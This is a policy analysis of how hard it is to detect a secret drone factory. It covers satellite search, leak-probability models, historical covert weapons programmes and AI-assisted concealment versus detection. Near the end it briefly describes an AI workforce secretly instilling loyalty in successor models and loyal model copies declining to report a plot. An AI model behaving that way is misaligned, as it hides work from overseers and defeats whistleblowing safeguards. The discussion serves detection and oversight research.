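A large intelligence agency could handle ten thousand false alarms. If each took half an hour to check, that would be 5,000 hours of work, or two to three analysts for a year. But the analysts would be looking at the same kind of roof that confused the software, and a second check is only useful if it draws on different evidence. In the first example, an independent check with the same error rates would cut the 1,000 false alarms to 10 and still flag 8 of the plants.

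A search for a very large plant is much easier. Total warehouse floor space in the United States would fill only about 15,000 buildings of 105,000 square metres, the low estimate for the bombardment case. Most warehouses are far smaller, so the number of that size must be much lower. A method with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag fewer than 150 of them. Large factories would add to the total, but analysts could investigate each one. This advantage disappears if the builder spreads production over many small sites.

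### Searching with a tip

Analysts usually have a reason to search a particular place rather than a whole country, such as a suspicious shipment, a report from an employee or a newspaper article. In late 2021, before the drone factory opened, CSIS counted about 82 facilities in the industrial zone at Yelabuga. If one of 82 facilities is a weapons plant and the method has the same error rates as in the invented example, an alarm is more likely than not to be real.

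A tip also makes good images affordable by narrowing the area to search. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, one set of images would cost about $140 million for the entire United States, but $750 for the Yelabuga zone, which covers about 50 square kilometres. Satellites could also photograph an area that small several times a day.

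Once analysts have a reason to examine a site, they can use archived images to find construction that went unnoticed at the time. Vantor's archive begins in 1999 and holds more than 125 petabytes, according to NASA's *Vantor Archive Imagery Added to Satellite Data Explorer* (2026). CSIS used old images to date the start of work on Yelabuga's first two halls to March 2021, long before anyone had a reason to watch them.

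A tip can lead analysts to the right place without confirming what the site is for, as happened to Albright and colleagues at Yelabuga in 2023. If the factory were a converted workshop, older images would show that the building had stood for years, and newer ones might show a few more cars outside. In the seizure case, a useful tip would have to include something close to an address, and an inspector sent there would learn more than satellite images could show.

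## Workforce size and the exposure of secret programmes

People who work in a hidden factory, deliver to it or live next door can reveal its address to investigators, who could not find it from satellite images alone. A larger workforce means more people who might talk. Building the seizure force could take as few as 20 workers, while building the bombardment force would take 18,000 to 33,000.

### A formula for leaks

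The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how the risk of exposure grows with the number of people involved. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, mainly wanted to know whether huge scientific hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. The model assumes that everyone involved is trying to keep the secret, that each person has the same small chance p of giving it away in any year, and that one leak is enough to expose it. If N people are involved for t years, the chance of exposure L is:

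- φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N
- L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Here φ is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year. The second line treats leaks as random events that can happen at any time.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it did. Setting L to one half and solving for p gives:

- p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N)

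| Secret | People (N) | Years (t) | p, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest figure, about four in a million, to bias the estimate in the conspirators' favour. For a plant with 20,000 workers, φ is 0.0785, and the chance of exposure within a year is 1 − e^(−0.0785), or 7.6 per cent. For 500 workers, φ is 0.002 and the chance is 0.2 per cent.

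The FBI case gives very different results. The next table applies the lowest and highest values of p to these two workforces and to the largest workforces in the seizure and occupation cases.

| Workforce | Period | Chance of exposure, lowest p | Chance of exposure, highest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (seizure case) | 6 months | 0.03% | 2% |
| 500 | 1 year | 0.2% | 11% |
| 5,000 (occupation case) | 2 years | 4% | 76% |
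| 20,000 (about the size of Yelabuga) | 1 year | 7.6% | 63% |

The formula understates the risk for large groups if p is high. Because φ is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, which limits the chance of exposure within a year to 63 per cent, however large the group. If φ were instead the expected number of leaks, N × p, the last two figures in the right-hand column would rise to 91 and 99 per cent.

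Grimes later found a different error. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, explains that the original formula works only if the number of people stays the same. If it changes, φ has to be added up over time:

- L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt)

The correction changes the results for a factory that is still hiring, but not for one with a constant workforce. With the lowest p, a workforce that grew steadily from nothing to 20,000 over a year would have a 3.9 per cent chance of exposure, about half that of a plant that had all its workers from the start.

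### Why the estimate is weak

Three cases are a very small sample, and Grimes could only use secrets that had come out. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen makes this objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), which builds on work by the philosophers David Coady and M Dentith. Coady points out that nobody can count the secrets that were never exposed, so nobody knows what share of all secrets they make up. If there are many unexposed secrets, Grimes's estimate of p is too high.

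Grimes accepts that this bias is possible but thinks the true p is probably higher than the estimate, because even small conspiracies such as Watergate were exposed quickly. However, Watergate is another secret that was exposed, so it doesn't help remove the bias.

The headcounts are also doubtful. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the NSA's entire staff, most of whom probably knew nothing about the programme. If only 300 people knew, p would be about 409 in a million, and a secret shared by 500 people would have a 17 per cent chance of exposure in a year instead of 0.2 per cent. Grimes chose large headcounts to keep p low.

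The same uncertainty applies to a drone factory. Everyone on the assembly line would know they were making drones, but perhaps only ten people would know that the owner planned to attack the government with them. Dentith notes that people can take part in a conspiracy without realising it. A worker who believed the drones were for the army could not reveal the plan, but might still tell a friend about the job.

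Dentith also argues that the three cases don't fit the model, because none of the people who exposed them was a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, exposed the FBI laboratory but took no part in the misconduct. Hagen thinks this objection goes slightly too far, since Whitehurst, Edward Snowden and Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, all worked for or with the institutions involved. However, the number of people who could have found out depends more on the nature of the secret than on the size of the institution.

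One leak does not always expose a secret. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to superiors between 1992 and 1997, and the FBI ignored them. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals for years, and Buxtun went to the press only after managers dismissed his concerns. A worried factory worker would likewise need to find someone willing to listen and able to act.

Coady also argues that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, so they can succeed even if they are exposed later. This argument is the more troubling one for anyone who relies on leaks as a safeguard, because someone building 10,000 drones might need to keep the secret for only six months.

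The model covers only leaks from inside. It leaves out satellites, customs officers, suppliers and spies, all of which add to the risk of exposure. The figures are therefore too uncertain to use as forecasts, but they illustrate how much a small workforce could help a builder keep a programme secret.

### Four secret programmes and how they came to light

Governments have run secret weapons programmes with far more workers than any of the three forces would need. The table gives approximate figures for four of these programmes.

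| Programme | Workforce | Time before discovery | Who found out, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States, from 1942 | 130,000 | Almost none for the Soviet Union, 3 years for the public | Soviet spies inside the project; the US government told the public after bombing Hiroshima |
| Biopreparat, Soviet Union, from 1973 | 30,000 | 16 years | Britain, from a senior scientist who defected in 1989 |
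| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, from about 2000 | No reliable figure | 2 years | An Iranian opposition group in exile, which announced it in 2002 |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria, from about 2001 | No reliable figure | 6 years | Israel, from photographs of the inside |

The Manhattan Project is the best test of the idea that one leak is enough to expose a secret programme. About 130,000 people were involved, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. Even with Grimes's lowest p, a group that size would have a 71 per cent chance of exposure within three years.

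Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) cites a declassified history of the Manhattan Project, which records more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorised people. Most seem to have been accidental. With 130,000 people over three years, that is roughly four leaks a year for every thousand people, nearly a thousand times Grimes's lowest estimate of p. In March 1944 the Cleveland Press published a story about a mysterious city in New Mexico run by J. Robert Oppenheimer, but most Americans knew nothing about the bomb until August 1945.

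The government could keep these leaks from spreading. In June 1943 Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, asked editors not to mention atomic energy or splitting atoms, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship*. When Senator Harry Truman's committee began investigating the project's spending, the Secretary of War asked him to stop, and Truman agreed.

The security officers who wrote the Manhattan Project's internal history in 1944 believed they had prevented any substantial loss of information. The Federation of American Scientists' *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* explains that they were wrong, because several Soviet agents and sympathisers had already penetrated the project. The Soviet Union kept what it knew to itself, so its spying did not make the project public.

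Efforts to keep a programme secret can also expose it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. If a company's leading drone engineers suddenly stopped publishing or moving to other employers, a rival might suspect that they were working on a secret weapon.

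Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, claimed to make medicines and vaccines, a cover closer to that of a robotics company. Western governments had been suspicious since 1979, when anthrax from a military laboratory killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Ten years later the defector Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run one of Biopreparat's institutes, gave Britain the first detailed account from inside. Unlike a private company's employees, Soviet scientists could not simply resign and move abroad.

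Several kinds of intelligence helped expose Al Kibar. German press reports say that American signals intelligence, which intercepts calls, messages and other transmissions, picked up unusually frequent phone calls between the site and North Korea in 2004. American officials later said that they had seen the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was. The photographs that identified it in 2007 reportedly came from a Syrian official's computer, so the official revealed the secret unintentionally.

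### The programmes that are missing from the record

Like Grimes's three examples, these four programmes all became known, so they cannot show how often governments keep such secrets. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and disclosed this in 1993. Other governments had suspected a weapons programme since the 1970s, but they learned the number of bombs from South Africa itself. If its president had said nothing, historians might still be arguing about the programme.

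Official inspections can miss a large programme too. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that international inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme until 1991. They concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq did the secret work elsewhere.

All these programmes also had the backing of governments, which could censor newspapers, open letters, stop employees from travelling and threaten them with prison. A private group that used such methods would be breaking the law, and the police could investigate it for that alone. The historical record therefore probably overstates a private group's chances of keeping a large secret.

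The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that a private group without a security service can still escape exposure for a while. It built a plant to make the nerve gas sarin at its compound near Mount Fuji. Neighbours complained about fumes in July 1994, and in November police chemists found sarin residue in soil nearby. But the police were wary of investigating a religious organisation and acted too slowly. They did not raid the compound until March 1995, two days after cult members released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people.

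A head of state would have most of the advantages that a private group lacks. Employees who thought the leader's drone force was an official secret might even feel a duty to keep quiet about it.

All the state programmes except Natanz stayed secret for at least three years before the public or an enemy government discovered them, and Natanz stayed secret for about two. The seizure force would take 6 to 12 months to build, so discovery on the same timescale would come too late to stop it. It might come early enough to stop the larger forces, which would take 22 to 51 months.

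### Hiding an AI project

Recent estimates of how well a government could hide an AI project are a useful comparison. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and each needs to know that the other is not running a secret project.

Plan A would trace existing AI chips through the records of the few companies that make and sell them. Its creators think this would locate 98.5 per cent of the chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). They calculate that a secret project with the other 1.5 per cent would need more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

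*Additional Research for Plan A* gives a more detailed estimate for a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal. It estimates with 80 per cent confidence that such an effort could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Members of the team had different intuitions, and they remain very uncertain.

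Applying the same percentages to drones gives some idea of how much harder it would be to rule out a small force:

- Ukraine's factories could make more than 8 million FPV drones a year at the start of 2026, so 0.1 to 1.4 per cent is 8,000 to 112,000 drones.
- The world's humanoid factories were shipping about 64,000 robots a year in the third quarter of 2026, so 0.1 to 1.4 per cent is about 60 to 900 robots.

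The seizure force falls near the bottom of the drone range, while the occupation force is more than 200 times the top of the robot range. Drones would be even easier to divert in practice, because hundreds of companies make them and their parts have many other uses. Drone production is also far more dispersed than AI computing power. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that about 99 per cent of that computing power is in large data centres that their owners could declare.

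The AI Futures Project also expects technology to help investigators. By 2040 in its scenario, reliable lie detectors and new ways of checking what AI systems do have made the two governments very confident that neither has a covert project. No one has yet built a lie detector that reliable, but if one existed, even a very small group of insiders would be a risk to the builder.

### Whether AI helps the hider or the seeker

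Allison and Herzog have modelled a similar contest over nuclear weapons. AI could help a government design a bomb with fewer experts and make parts that it would otherwise have to import. It could also help inspectors to analyse satellite images, shipping records and bank transfers. The model gives each side a score, P for concealment and D for detection. The chance of detecting a secret programme is:

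- d = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

Detection starts with a score of 50 against 20 for concealment, which makes discovery almost certain. The chance of detection is 55 per cent when the scores are equal and 12 per cent when concealment is 10 points ahead, so the outcome depends heavily on when concealment overtakes detection.

Allison and Herzog expect AI companies to improve concealment steadily without intending to, because a model that is good at science and engineering is useful for many purposes, including this one. Detection has tended to improve in jumps after a crisis. For example, inspectors gained wider powers only after the discovery of Iraq's programme.

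The table gives the chance of at least one undetected nuclear weapons programme within ten years, assuming that more governments are tempted to try as concealment gets easier.

| Initial doubling time for concealment tools | With modest improvements in detection | With large, early improvements in detection |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Almost 0 |
| 25 months | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 76% | 59% |

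Early investment in detection works very well if AI improves slowly but much less well if it improves fast. Allison and Herzog think that in the fast case governments would gain more by restricting the tools or reducing countries' desire for nuclear weapons.

Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to think about policy, not as a forecast, and its starting scores are their own judgement. The assumption that governments will make about one secret attempt every 20 years is also partly a judgement. They check it against the programmes uncovered since 1991, but that record leaves out any that remain hidden.

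The comparison with nuclear programmes probably makes a secret drone programme look easier to detect than it would be. A nuclear programme needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which usually takes large, distinctive plants to make. The only comparable material in small drones is explosive, and ten tonnes of it is much easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant.

### Fewer insiders

Automation would reduce the number of people who could reveal a project. Forethought describes a chief executive who tells an AI workforce to make its successors secretly loyal, without any other human knowing. That project is entirely software. A factory would be much harder to hide because its builders would also have to obtain land, machines, power and materials.

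If automation cut the workforce of a plant the size of Yelabuga from 20,000 to 1,000, the chance of a leak within a year would fall, by Grimes's formula, from 7.6 to 0.4 per cent with the lowest p, or from 63 to 20 per cent with the highest. Automation would make much less difference for the seizure force, which takes so few people anyway.

The remaining employees might be more dangerous to the builder than the ones robots replaced, because they would be the engineers and managers who understood the whole operation. But with fewer suspects, a leak would be easier to trace, and the builder could choose these employees for their loyalty and pay them very well. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo wants stronger legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. Such protection would matter more as the number of potential whistleblowers fell.

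A company working on advanced AI would also have a good excuse for strict secrecy. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests keeping the most valuable AI models in heavily secured data centres modelled on the sealed rooms where American officials handle secret documents. These precautions make sense against foreign spies, but they would also give managers a lawful reason to search staff and stop them from learning about one another's work.

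Many people outside the company would still each see a small part of the factory, including builders, electricians, delivery drivers, fire inspectors and insurers. Most would have no reason to be suspicious, but an investigator could question them all and combine what they knew.

Some of that information is already in public records. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI uses images, land-use maps and gas turbine permits to estimate the capacity of American data centres. This method doesn't require anyone inside the companies to leak information. A small drone workshop would leave fewer such records because it wouldn't need its own turbines.

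The AI systems running the factory would create another kind of evidence, because they would need to store designs, orders, test results and instructions to manage production, perhaps in more detail than human managers would. A court could order the company to hand over these records, and a foreign agency could try to steal them, as Israel reportedly did with the Syrian photographs. The owner could delete or falsify the records, so they would be much more reliable if someone outside the company also held a copy.

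An AI system might also report the project or refuse to help. But a thousand copies of one AI model would be a much weaker safeguard than a thousand employees. Grimes's formula assumes that each person decides independently, while copies of the same model would probably make the same decision. If the owner had made the model loyal, probably none of them would report anything.

### What intelligence agencies gain

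Intelligence agencies can use AI to search far more records than human analysts could read. In 2019 the US Defense Intelligence Agency ran an operation called Sable Spear, in which a contractor used AI to look for companies involved in the illegal fentanyl trade. Fortune (2024) reports that the AI found twice as many companies and five times as many people engaged in illegal or suspicious business as analysts working without AI. It connected them mostly through data from the internet and the dark web.

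The search was easier because drug suppliers have to find customers, and some do so online. A secret drone builder has nothing to sell, but it has to buy parts and explosives. Similar software could look for unusual combinations of purchases, at least among companies with no ordinary reason to buy those things together.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make human spies more important. It predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and widely available, but also flood investigators with disinformation and noise. AI may also make electronic communications less secure, which would help eavesdroppers but make it riskier for agencies to contact their own sources. A person who has been inside a hidden factory could help analysts decide which conflicting reports to believe.

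However, an automated factory would have few people for an agency to recruit. The article also warns that security services could use AI to predict where intelligence officers will meet their sources. A head of state could use the country's security service in this way to protect a secret drone force. A private builder could monitor its own staff, but would find it much harder to follow every supplier, inspector and former employee whom an agency might approach.
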